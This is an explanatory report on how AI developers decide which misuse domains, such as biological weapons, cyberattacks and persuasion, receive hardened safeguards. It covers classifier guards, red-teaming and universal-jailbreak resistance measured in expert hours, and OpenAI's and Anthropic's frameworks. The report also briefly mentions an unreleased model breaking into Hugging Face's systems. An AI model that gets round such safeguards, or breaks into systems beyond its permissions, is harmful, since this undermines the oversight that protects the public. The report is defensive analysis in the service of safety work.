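# How AI developers choose which kinds of misuse get the strongest safeguards

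## What hardened safeguards are and five criteria for placing them

A large language model is a general tool that can help a student balance a chemical equation or help someone cause harm, so developers add protections. Most of these stop little more than casual requests. For a few kinds of misuse, developers build hardened safeguards, which they design and test to hold against people who persistently try to get round them. They did this first for biological weapons, in 2025, and then for cyberattacks, in 2026. Fraud, explosives, self-harm and political persuasion mostly get lighter measures. Developers plan safeguards for each of these classes of misuse, called harm domains, and because their effort is limited, they have to choose which domains to harden.

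### The layers on a deployed model

The innermost layer is in the model itself, which the developer trains to decline dangerous requests. These trained refusals cover every subject, but people can often talk a model out of them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for most harmful questions in a domain, so whoever has one can use it repeatedly.

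A classifier guard is a separate AI system that reads the main model's inputs and outputs and blocks a defined class of content. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains how its staff build one. They first write down which uses are prohibited, which are related to the threat but could be legitimate, and which are plainly harmless. They use that document to generate artificial conversations of each kind, then train the guard on them to block the harmful ones and let the rest through. The guard runs while the main model is still writing, so it can stop an answer partway.

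Offline monitoring uses slower systems to review stored conversations afterwards. Because no user is waiting for a reply, these systems can spend more computation on each conversation. They cannot stop misuse as it happens, but they show the developer how often the live guard missed misuse or blocked a harmless request.

Account bans target the user. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that temporarily suspends users after repeated suspicious requests, then warns them, then bans them. In egregious cases, a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Bans do little if users can immediately open new accounts, so the developer also checks users' identities.

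Trusted access gives vetted users abilities that the developer withholds from everyone else. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may need answers that a safeguard blocks. Anthropic grants exemptions to organisations that it already knows and that pass checks on their legitimacy, security and record of following its rules. It can switch the safeguard back on if it sees signs of misuse.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for handling its most severe risks, groups much the same measures by what a developer could claim for them: that users cannot extract the dangerous help, that monitoring catches them before the harm grows too large, or that the people who have access will not misuse it.

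Any of these layers can be soft or hard. Anthropic required its first hardened model to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". To meet this standard, the company had to map the threat, combine several defences, pay outsiders to attack them (red-teaming), and show that it could fix a newly found vulnerability within days or weeks. It also offers rewards for reported jailbreaks and has contractors look for others on public forums and black markets. The company aims to deny attackers steady help over a long project, not to withhold single facts found in any textbook, though its safeguards often block those too.

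The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) measures how hard safeguards are to break in hours of expert labour. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that attacks models in cooperation with their developers. Between two models released six months apart, the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, though they still broke every system they tested. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the same team's work, compared domains on a single model and reported about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. He calls time to break a rough metric. These times are also for specialists, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer.

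More capable models do not automatically have this protection. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no correlation between a model's score on a science benchmark and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Resistance was higher when a company had put more effort into its defences, and companies had put most of that effort into biology.

### Why a developer cannot harden everything

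Computing is the most visible cost, and it has fallen quickly. An early version of Anthropic's classifier guard added 23% to the computing bill and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage successor. A detector that needs very little computing monitors the main model's internal activity in every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. This system costs about one-fortieth as much to run as an intermediate single-stage guard, and it refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Computing costs are therefore a weaker excuse for leaving a domain unprotected than they were in early 2025.

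The labour needed has not fallen in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues put their final system through about 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts, all aimed at eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The attackers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. None of that work carries over to fraud. A new domain needs its own written definition of what to block, its own training examples, specialists who can judge whether an answer is dangerous, and another campaign of attacks. The work also has no natural end. In the bounty programme for an intermediate version of the same guard, nobody found a jailbreak that unlocked all the questions in full detail, but experts working outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks.

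A guard also blocks some legitimate requests by mistake. A guard with a 0.38% refusal rate blocks 3,800 requests per million, and one with a 0.05% rate blocks 500. Some of those refusals are correct, so these figures are upper limits on the number of mistakes. An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are affected. A biology guard never affects someone asking for recipes, but it may affect a virologist daily. Cunningham and colleagues observed that their low-compute detector, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did.

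The problem grows with the share of dual-use requests, whose answers can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a category with few benign uses may be easier to safeguard without hindering legitimate use. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, whereas millions could innocently ask for a persuasive letter requesting payment.

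Safeguards also have little time to work against some harms, such as phishing, where a model can write a convincing message in one reply. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits projects that take an attacker days or weeks of repeated questions, and is difficult to apply where a handful of requests is enough or where many different routes lead to the harm.

### The five criteria

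Five properties of a domain bear on whether it deserves a hardened safeguard.

Severity is the loss from one successful misuse. It is much higher for a contagious pathogen, which could kill a great many people, than for a forged invoice, which costs one firm money.

Irreversibility is the degree to which a harm, once begun, cannot be stopped, repaired or compensated. A bank can freeze a fraudulent transfer and refund the victim, but nobody can recall an infection that has started to spread. Irreversibility is separate from severity, since engineers can end a long regional power cut, which is severe, while one person's death is a smaller loss but permanent.

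Counterfactual uplift is how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success compared with what it would be without the model. If a would-be burglar can find a clear lock-picking video in a minute, a chatbot that explains the same technique gives him almost no uplift, even if the transcript looks alarming. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the estimator starts with the attacker's success rate without a language model, judges what the rate would be with one, allows for time lost to the model's errors, and then checks whether the difference between the two rates is believable.

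The attacker pool is everyone who intends to cause the harm and could attempt it with the model's help. The pool is very large for fraud and very small for mass killing. Idle curiosity does not count as an attempt. Clymer and colleagues define an attempt as more than two weeks of work towards large-scale harm by a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

Substitution means that a blocked attacker switches to another model, method or target. If one chatbot refuses to help a swindler but another writes him equally good letters, the first refusal has protected nobody.

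Developers have to weigh all five criteria against what blocking costs them and, more importantly, the work it prevents legitimate users from doing. A safeguard that refuses every question about software flaws hinders some attackers, but it also hinders every administrator trying to patch a network.

### Putting the criteria into a formula

Three of the criteria multiply together into a yearly figure:

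*harm added by AI per year = serious attempts per year × uplift in success probability × loss per success*

The value of a safeguard follows from it:

*benefit = harm added per year × share of that harm the safeguard blocks − cost of wrongly blocked requests*

The attacker pool determines the number of attempts, and severity determines the loss. Substitution lowers the share of attempts blocked, because an attacker who succeeds by other means has not been stopped. None of the terms accounts for irreversibility. The last term also requires an uncomfortable conversion, since the harm may be measured in lives and the safeguard's burden in lost hours of research.

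Clymer and colleagues give a fuller version of the same idea. They write the yearly risk as

*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

where *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* the damage per success, *p(t)* the chance that an attacker succeeds after investing time *t*, and *f(t)* the distribution of how much time attackers are willing to invest. The developer computes *R* once for a world without the AI model and once for a world with the guarded model, and the difference is the harm added.

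This calculation measures a safeguard by how much it delays an attacker. An attacker who needs *r* answers and can get *Q* a day from an unguarded model finishes in *r/Q* days. Getting around the safeguard for *r* requests takes a further *E(r)* days, which red-teamers can estimate by trying it themselves. The attacker then needs *r/Q + E(r)* days to reach the chance of success he would otherwise have had after *r/Q* days. If a hypothetical safeguard turns 40 days of work into 100, only attackers willing to work for 100 days get as far as before. The "share blocked" in the short formula is the share of added successes that are prevented because attackers give up first.

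The short formula assumes that AI changes only the probability of success, not the number of attempts or the loss per success. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of different cyberattacks from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the probability of success and the damage per success. No single factor drove the increase in risk across their results, but each contributed in some scenarios. The complete calculation therefore multiplies all the factors with AI and subtracts the same product without AI. If a model leaves a success rate of 5% unchanged but doubles the attempts from 10,000 to 20,000, the short formula gives zero, even though the number of successful attacks rises by 500.

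With that caveat, consider two domains. Every number in the table is invented.

| Domain | Serious attempts per year | Uplift | Lives lost per success | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Y | 10,000 | 0.01 | 5 | 500 |
| X, with a lower uplift | 10 | 0.00002 | 1,000,000 | 200 |

If blocking X and blocking Y have equal downsides, X deserves the stronger safeguard in the first two rows and Y deserves it in the last two. The only change is in an uplift so small that most people would call it zero in either case.

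No practicable trial could distinguish an uplift of 0.0001 from one of 0.00002. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) presents one of the largest studies of its kind to date, in which 527 people without specialist knowledge produced attack plans and 67 experts assessed them. If 527 people could each carry out a real attempt, the model would add 0.05 successes on average at the higher value and 0.01 at the lower, so the most likely result in both cases is no extra successes. Even with 50,000 participants, the expected number of extra successes would be only five at the higher value and one at the lower, and nobody could permit the attempts. Researchers therefore measure stand-ins, such as the quality of a written plan, and someone has to judge how much a better plan raises the chance of mass death.

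Other inputs may be even more uncertain than uplift. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. The experts' estimates of quantities (attackers, attempts, damage) varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a count of attackers has no such limit. Even so, in the invented example, an error of a little over a factor of two in any one entry for X is enough to reverse the order, and a factor of two would be close agreement among experts estimating the number of would-be mass murderers.

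Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. Clymer and colleagues call their own model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and add that a developer who responds to the uncertainty by always assuming the worst risks "crying wolf". The formula is still useful for identifying which input a decision depends on. Two people who disagree about X can use it to find out that they disagree about the uplift, and stop arguing about whether the weapon is terrible.

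### What expected deaths leave out

Almost nobody would regard the situations in the first two rows as similar, even though their expected deaths per year are within a factor of two of each other. In domain Y, the model adds about 100 successful attacks a year, each killing five people. In domain X, it adds on average one successful attack every thousand years, which kills a million people.

One reason is irreversibility. When there are a hundred small attacks a year, a developer's staff can see which requests preceded them, tighten the safeguard and check whether the number of attacks falls. In Domain X, they get no such feedback until the loss has already happened. They can loosen an overly strict safeguard the next month, so being too strict does less harm than the formula implies.

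Another is the tail, the rare and extreme outcomes. The figure of 1,000,000 lives is an average. It could describe attacks that each kill about a million people, or attacks of which 99 in 100 kill nobody and the last kills 100 million. The formula gives the same result for both. But in the second case the whole estimate depends on an event that has no precedent, and even good evidence about the ordinary attempts does little to improve it.

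Aversion to catastrophe is a contested value judgement. Its defenders can argue that a million deaths at once destroy hospitals, governments and supply chains, and so cause further deaths that a count of direct victims misses. But a better estimate of the losses would include those further deaths. The value judgement is that losing a million lives at once is worse than losing them separately, even when the total number of deaths is the same. Someone who holds this view will sometimes protect X and accept a larger expected number of deaths in Y.

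### Ranking domains or setting a bar

A developer can apply these criteria in two ways. It can rank the domains by expected harm and harden them from the top down until the money runs out or users lose patience. Or it can set thresholds and harden every domain that passes all of them.

People usually begin by ranking risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgements of 272 experts. One anonymous participant ranked the dangers by probability and magnitude of harm, and put chemical and biological misuse among the top three. But the ranking did not depend on expected harm alone, because the expert had first set aside some highly probable harms, such as privacy breaches, that they thought governance or technical fixes would probably deal with soon.

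Ranking counts everything, including many small harms. But it needs a number for every domain in a common unit, and, as the example above shows, the order can flip on a difference that no one can measure. Thresholds require less information. A rule that admits any domain where one success could kill thousands includes X at either value of the uplift and excludes Y, so the decision is stable. But the rule ignores Y's 500 expected deaths a year because no single attack in Y is large enough. If the rule also requires a minimum uplift, say 0.00005, deciding whether a domain meets it raises the same measurement problem as ranking.

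A rule based on the worst single incident will miss harms that build up across many incidents. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts the catastrophic events that CBRN weapons cause with misinformation, whose effects compound over time and may become intolerable even if no single campaign is. It concludes that the two need different handling.

Murray and colleagues object more generally to the thresholds in current use. Most are capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards under a developer's policy. Because the developer never measures the risk itself, nobody can say how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. Clymer and colleagues propose setting the threshold on expected harm instead, so that a developer releases a model only if the estimated yearly damage with safeguards in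 place stays below a fixed level. This answers the objection but brings back every uncertain number in the formula. Developers have mostly preferred the cruder capability thresholds. OpenAI, for example, tracks a capability most closely only if the risk it creates meets all five of its written criteria.

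## OpenAI's written test and why persuasion failed it

OpenAI published its five criteria in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. A capability that meets all five becomes a Tracked Category. OpenAI tests for it in every release the framework covers, and must have strong safeguards in place before deploying a model that crosses a set threshold. A capability that misses any criterion goes on a research list or drops out of the framework.

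### The five criteria

- **Plausible.** It must be possible to trace a causal path from the AI capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** A plausible threat must lead to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
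- **Net new.** Without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome at that scale, with that kind of attacker or at that cost. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as its example of a baseline.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** Once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is bound to follow because no feasible remedy exists.

"Net new" is a yes-or-no version of counterfactual uplift, and whether an outcome counts as new depends heavily on how someone describes it. A biological weapon is not new in itself, because a government with a large laboratory could have made one in 2021, but a lone person with basic training making the same weapon would be new.

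The word "or" in the last criterion means that the harm need not be irreversible. A cyberattack that shuts down hospitals for a week qualifies because its harm is immediate, even though engineers can restore the computers. None of the five criteria concerns how many people would attempt the harm.

OpenAI set the severity threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. It says its other safety measures cover many harms below the threshold. It does not say whether the deaths or losses must come from one event or can add up over many.

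Each Tracked Category can have two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold opens a route with no ready precedent, and needs safeguards while it is still under development. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI calls the process a "holistic risk assessment", so people must still use judgement when they apply the criteria.

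### Meta's earlier version and an unfinished rewrite

OpenAI based its test partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, and credits Meta in a footnote. Meta limited its framework to outcomes that were plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI put numbers on the severity requirement and made measurability a separate criterion. Meta had only a weaker, related condition as part of plausibility, where it wanted threat scenarios that someone could simulate.

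The 2025 criteria still appear to be in force, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Before the report, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model became Critical. But on 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the Astra model Critical in cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 framework as the basis for the rating. Among the posts from 7 October to 9 November, OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists an updated Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework.

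OpenAI has continued to rate its models under the existing scheme. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported one such rating on 5 November. The blogger thezvi's commentary on a later release, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's assessment of two new models. The assessment covers the same three categories as in April 2025, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and persuasion has not been restored.

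### Biology, cyber and nuclear weapons under the test

OpenAI does not publish a score for each domain on each criterion, so readers have to infer its reasons from its descriptions of the threats.

OpenAI treats biological and chemical weapons as a single category. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole production cycle without a human when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI estimates that spreading the Critical ability could cause millions of deaths and that society would have few defences.

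The category meets all five criteria fairly easily. Specialists can describe how advice could lead to a weapon, and OpenAI has tests for the stages in between. The possible death toll is far above the severity threshold. Novices would gain an ability they didn't have before, and a spreading infection meets the last criterion.

OpenAI builds safeguards against both biological and chemical weapons but evaluates biology first, because biological threats could be more severe. It uses the biological results as the indicator for the whole category. This saves effort, and it probably works as long as models improve at both sciences together. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology could wrongly be rated below the threshold.

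Cybersecurity qualifies less obviously. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. The danger OpenAI describes at this level is a larger volume of existing kinds of attack, new only in scale and cost, which could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Single catastrophes become a concern at the Critical level, where one actor could break into military or industrial systems.

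Besides the threat from human criminals, OpenAI tracks cyber because a model that can act alone for long periods and get past the company's technical controls could undermine its ability to monitor every other risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on LessWrong, points out that cyber is the only category in which a High rating triggers safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. Its author was moderately worried about the framework's thresholds, especially those for cyber. Setting a cyber threshold too high would delay safeguards against both human misuse and the model's own misbehaviour.

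Nuclear and radiological weapons moved the other way, from the tracked list to a list of Research Categories, which are capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. OpenAI gives two reasons. A bomb-maker needs fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics, which are hard to get. The knowledge needed to build a working weapon is also classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

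These reasons bear on different criteria. The physical barriers limit uplift, since an attacker with perfect instructions would still need uranium. That is a good argument for giving nuclear weapons a lower priority than biological ones, whose materials are easier to obtain. Secrecy limits what OpenAI can measure, but it doesn't reduce the danger. It could even increase the danger, because a model that worked out something governments keep secret would give an attacker information they could not find elsewhere.

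The move removed the fixed threshold that would automatically trigger a safeguard for nuclear weapons, but OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons and tests whether they do. It considers nuclear risks likely to be far more severe than radiological ones and gives them priority in its research. If a model offers meaningful help, OpenAI plans to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government.

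### What follows from requiring all five

A risk must meet all five criteria to pass OpenAI's test, whereas the expected-harm formula lets a very high severity make up for a low probability. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a risk meets each criterion. If the five judgements are independent, the chance that it meets all of them is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the risk will probably fail even though it is likely to meet each criterion. The judgements are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but requiring every criterion tends to keep the list of qualifying risks short.

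A short list leaves OpenAI's staff more time for each domain on it. The rule also makes it hard to add a domain in response to public pressure, because a frightening story about the domain doesn't meet any of the criteria by itself.

"Measurable" is the only one of the five criteria that describes the state of testing rather than the harm. A domain can fail it today and pass next year because someone has written a better evaluation, even if the danger hasn't changed. The criterion has a practical basis, since a developer cannot tell when a model has crossed a threshold without a way to test for it. But it also rewards neglect, because a domain stays off the list if nobody invests in evaluations for it. OpenAI partly addresses this with its Research Categories, for which it promises to develop evaluations and review the evidence periodically, but it did not include persuasion among them.

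Because the baseline is fixed at 2021, OpenAI has to count all the danger added since then. If the baseline moved forward each year, every new model would look harmless compared with the one before it, and small increases could add up to a large danger without any of them counting as new.

A separate provision, the marginal-risk clause, allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information showing that they are.

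The argument for the clause is that attackers whom OpenAI stops can turn to a rival instead, so its strength depends on how weak the rival's safeguards are. In an invented example, OpenAI's safeguard stops 90% of serious attempts, the rival's stops 40%, and everyone OpenAI stops then tries the rival. If the two safeguards fail independently, 36% of attackers get help from neither (0.9 × 0.4). If OpenAI relaxes its safeguard to stop only 50%, that share falls to 20% (0.5 × 0.4). The share of attackers who succeed then rises from 64% to 80%, even though OpenAI is still more protective than its rival. Relaxing makes no difference only if the rival stops nobody.

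So the promise to keep stronger safeguards than the rival protects very little on its own. If several companies had such a clause, each could weaken its safeguards as the others did, while keeping them slightly stronger than the weakest. The condition about overall risk is the one that matters, and OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. OpenAI's summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), repeats the conditions but gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase.

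### Would the developer notice misuse in time?

One objection, raised on LessWrong in April 2025, is that such heavy preparation may be unnecessary. OpenAI hosts its models, meaning they run on its own computers and users reach them over the internet. The company can therefore read the traffic, close accounts and change the safeguards overnight. On this view, the developer would notice misuse of a hosted model while it was still small and could respond then.

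For many harms this is reasonable. Someone running a large influence campaign or a phishing operation has to keep producing messages, and the targets see them. Early cases do limited damage. A company that over-prepared for such harms would refuse more requests and gain little.

The argument fits biology badly. An attacker may need the model's help for only a few weeks, then work for months in a laboratory where OpenAI sees nothing. Closing the account would not remove the knowledge the attacker had already gained. The first public sign of success could be an outbreak, and identifying its cause would not by itself stop a contagious disease from spreading.

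The remaining objection is that OpenAI might notice the requests before any harm occurs. Hosting does have this advantage, because a biological project takes many questions, which leave a record. But it depends on a monitoring system good enough to tell a patient attacker from a graduate student, and on staff who act in time. A developer that relies on these has already built a strong safeguard. OpenAI notes that it learns about existing risks from past deployments, whereas a net-new risk may call for significant safeguards against a harm that has never occurred.

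### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

Persuasion was a tracked risk in the first version of the framework, a 2023 beta. OpenAI removed it from the second version, stating that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It referred to its definition of severe harm but did not name the criteria that persuasion failed. Another critique by thezvi, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, treats the removal as the first big change in the document and objects that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key areas of risk.

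Persuasion does poorly on some of the criteria and surprisingly well on others. Propaganda has preceded mass killings, so a path to thousands of deaths is plausible, but it depends on the decisions of many people, and a model's contribution would be hard to establish. The effects usually build up over months, so they aren't instantaneous. They also aren't clearly irreversible, because opponents can answer false claims, though an election is harder to undo. Governments were already running influence campaigns with paid staff well before 2021, but a model would change the cost and scale of these campaigns, and OpenAI's novelty criterion explicitly takes both into account.

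That last point fits poorly with how OpenAI treats cyber. OpenAI tracks cyber at the High level because a model could multiply familiar kinds of attacks, but a model could also multiply familiar kinds of influence campaigns. A cyberattack does damage its target directly, and testers can reproduce it on a practice network, while nobody can rehearse the manipulation of an electorate. Those differences in directness and testability don't show that persuasion would do less harm in total.

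Parts of persuasion are easy to measure. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations matter because they show that people acted, whereas people may tell a researcher they have changed their minds without acting on it. The comparison with professionals is also relevant to novelty, since a campaign in 2021 could hire canvassers but had no way to reach every voter at once with something more persuasive.

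The results fall well short of OpenAI's severity bar. Giving to a charity after a conversation is easy, legal and probably welcome to the donor. Success at fundraising gives only weak evidence about whether the same person could be persuaded to take part in violence or abandon a firmly held political loyalty. OpenAI's criterion requires a test that closely tracks the potential for severe harm, but a donation experiment measures persuasive skill without showing how much of it is needed to cause a catastrophe.

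Experts give persuasion more weight than OpenAI does. The study of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, placed false information among the five most severe risks. It used the Delphi method, in which participants give their judgements over several rounds and can revise them after seeing how the group answered. This reduces the influence of a few outspoken participants and lets people correct misunderstandings.

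The ranking still reflects opinion rather than measurement, and experts who read the same news can make the same mistake. "False information" also differs from persuasion. A chatbot that invents a medical fact spreads false information with no manipulator involved, and a manipulator can persuade people using only true statements. The ranking is evidence that informed people consider the harm severe. But OpenAI's test requires more than severity, and the ranking provides little evidence about whether the harm is net new or sudden.

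In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the thresholds in its safety framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings over the course of their interactions with the model, with severe harm as the expected result. Because Google DeepMind considers expected harm at a severe scale, an effect that builds up across many conversations can count. The company also applies safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, so adding this one did not commit it to leaving weaker models unprotected.

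### OpenAI's reply and what tracking would add

OpenAI answers that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It forbids using its products to manipulate political views, restricts political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates influence operations that use its models. It also sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that develops technical records of where media came from, and has supported bills on such records in Florida and California.

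Investigation is probably a better tool against organised persuasion campaigns than a classifier guard that blocks individual answers. A single persuasive message usually looks harmless, and the same paragraph could come from a charity, a candidate or a foreign intelligence service, so a guard that reads one conversation has little evidence of misuse. An investigator who can compare hundreds of accounts may see that they all promote the same story on the same day.

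Records of origin help less, because they can show that a photograph came from an AI system but do nothing for a person who already knows he is talking to a chatbot and finds it convincing. The Model Spec covers more of that case. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that in the October 2026 revision, OpenAI includes human agency among five core values and expects models to help users make their own decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the revision.

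The strongest argument for tracking persuasion is that OpenAI commits to testing the capability in every Tracked Category in each major deployment and publishing the results. OpenAI says it still studies how persuasive its models are, but it has made no such commitment about persuasion outside the framework. Regular measurements would show whether each new model is more persuasive than the last, and they would be useful even if the right remedy turned out to be societal measures rather than blocking. OpenAI could have gotten much of this benefit without promising a hardened safeguard by making persuasion a Research Category.

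### Back on a list, for legal reasons

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document that does list the risk, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It explains how the company meets its duties under new laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice. It covers cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

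| Domain | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, with High and Critical thresholds | Listed, with three risk tiers |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked, with High and Critical thresholds | Listed, with three risk tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | Listed under CBRN, but the upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats |
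| Persuasion or manipulation | Removed | Listed, with no tiers |

The governance document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework sets its threshold at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. Even the lower threshold is a poor fit for persuasion, because a manipulated election might kill nobody and destroy no property, but OpenAI still lists manipulation by name.

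Although manipulation is now on the list, OpenAI handles the risk much as it did in 2025. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories, but describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and says it is at an early stage of working out how to assess it. It expects monitoring after release to work better than evaluations beforehand. It has not promised to do anything more if a model reaches a particular level of persuasive ability.

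## Biological weapons: Anthropic's first hardened domain

Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy matches a model's abilities with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels. ASL-2, the baseline, includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. ASL-3 adds hardened safeguards, and Anthropic first used it in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

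### A precaution, not a finding

Anthropic's policy called for ASL-3 once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it had not determined whether the model could do this, but it had been unable to rule it out. The policy required the stronger protections in that case too.

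The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had improved on exercises that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon, but it stayed far enough below the threshold to keep ASL-2 protections. Opus 4 did better on tasks about acquiring a virus, and Anthropic saw more concerning behaviour in sessions with expert testers. Some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any other model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, also improved but did not come near the threshold.

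Anthropic gave two reasons for activating the protections before it knew whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold. It wanted them ready before they were needed, and it expected to make mistakes at first and wanted to start fixing them early. Neither reason was about what Opus 4 could do, and the company kept the option of removing the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. The activation is therefore poor evidence that Opus 4 could have helped anyone build a weapon.

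Half of ASL-3 concerns theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model without any safeguards. Anthropic lists more than 100 security controls against this, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The files are so large that copying them under this limit would take a long time, which would give staff a better chance of noticing.

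### Why the guards target universal jailbreaks

Anthropic developed its threat model with outside specialists, including the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It does not name the weapons it worries about most, because doing so might encourage attempts, but it has published its general reasoning.

Making and using a biological weapon takes a long time, knowledge and skill. Attempts often fail, and people frequently get stuck at one or more steps. A non-expert would therefore have to keep returning to the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates dozens of queries over weeks or months. The answers would also have to be reliable, because non-experts usually cannot check scientific claims themselves, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper that introduced Anthropic's classifier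 guards.

This attacker would need a universal jailbreak that does not make the answers much worse, so Anthropic set out to make such jailbreaks rare, hard to find and short-lived. When Anthropic first made this commitment, these jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a simplified model in which an attacker has to complete a series of steps. Their most successful tester obtained detailed answers to six questions out of ten, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a partial one. If partial answers were useless, an attacker would complete all of ten steps only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). This calculation assumes the steps are independent, but a universal jailbreak gives an attacker the answers to most of the steps together, so the only protection left is the difficulty of finding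 one.

Anthropic expected that the public could find a highly effective universal jailbreak on at most one day in every five to ten. An attacker working on a 60-day project could therefore have access on up to 6 to 12 days. Whether that is enough depends on whether he knows his questions in advance and can save them for those days. Anthropic's account of the work suggests that most of them would instead arise from experiments that go wrong in ways he did not foresee.

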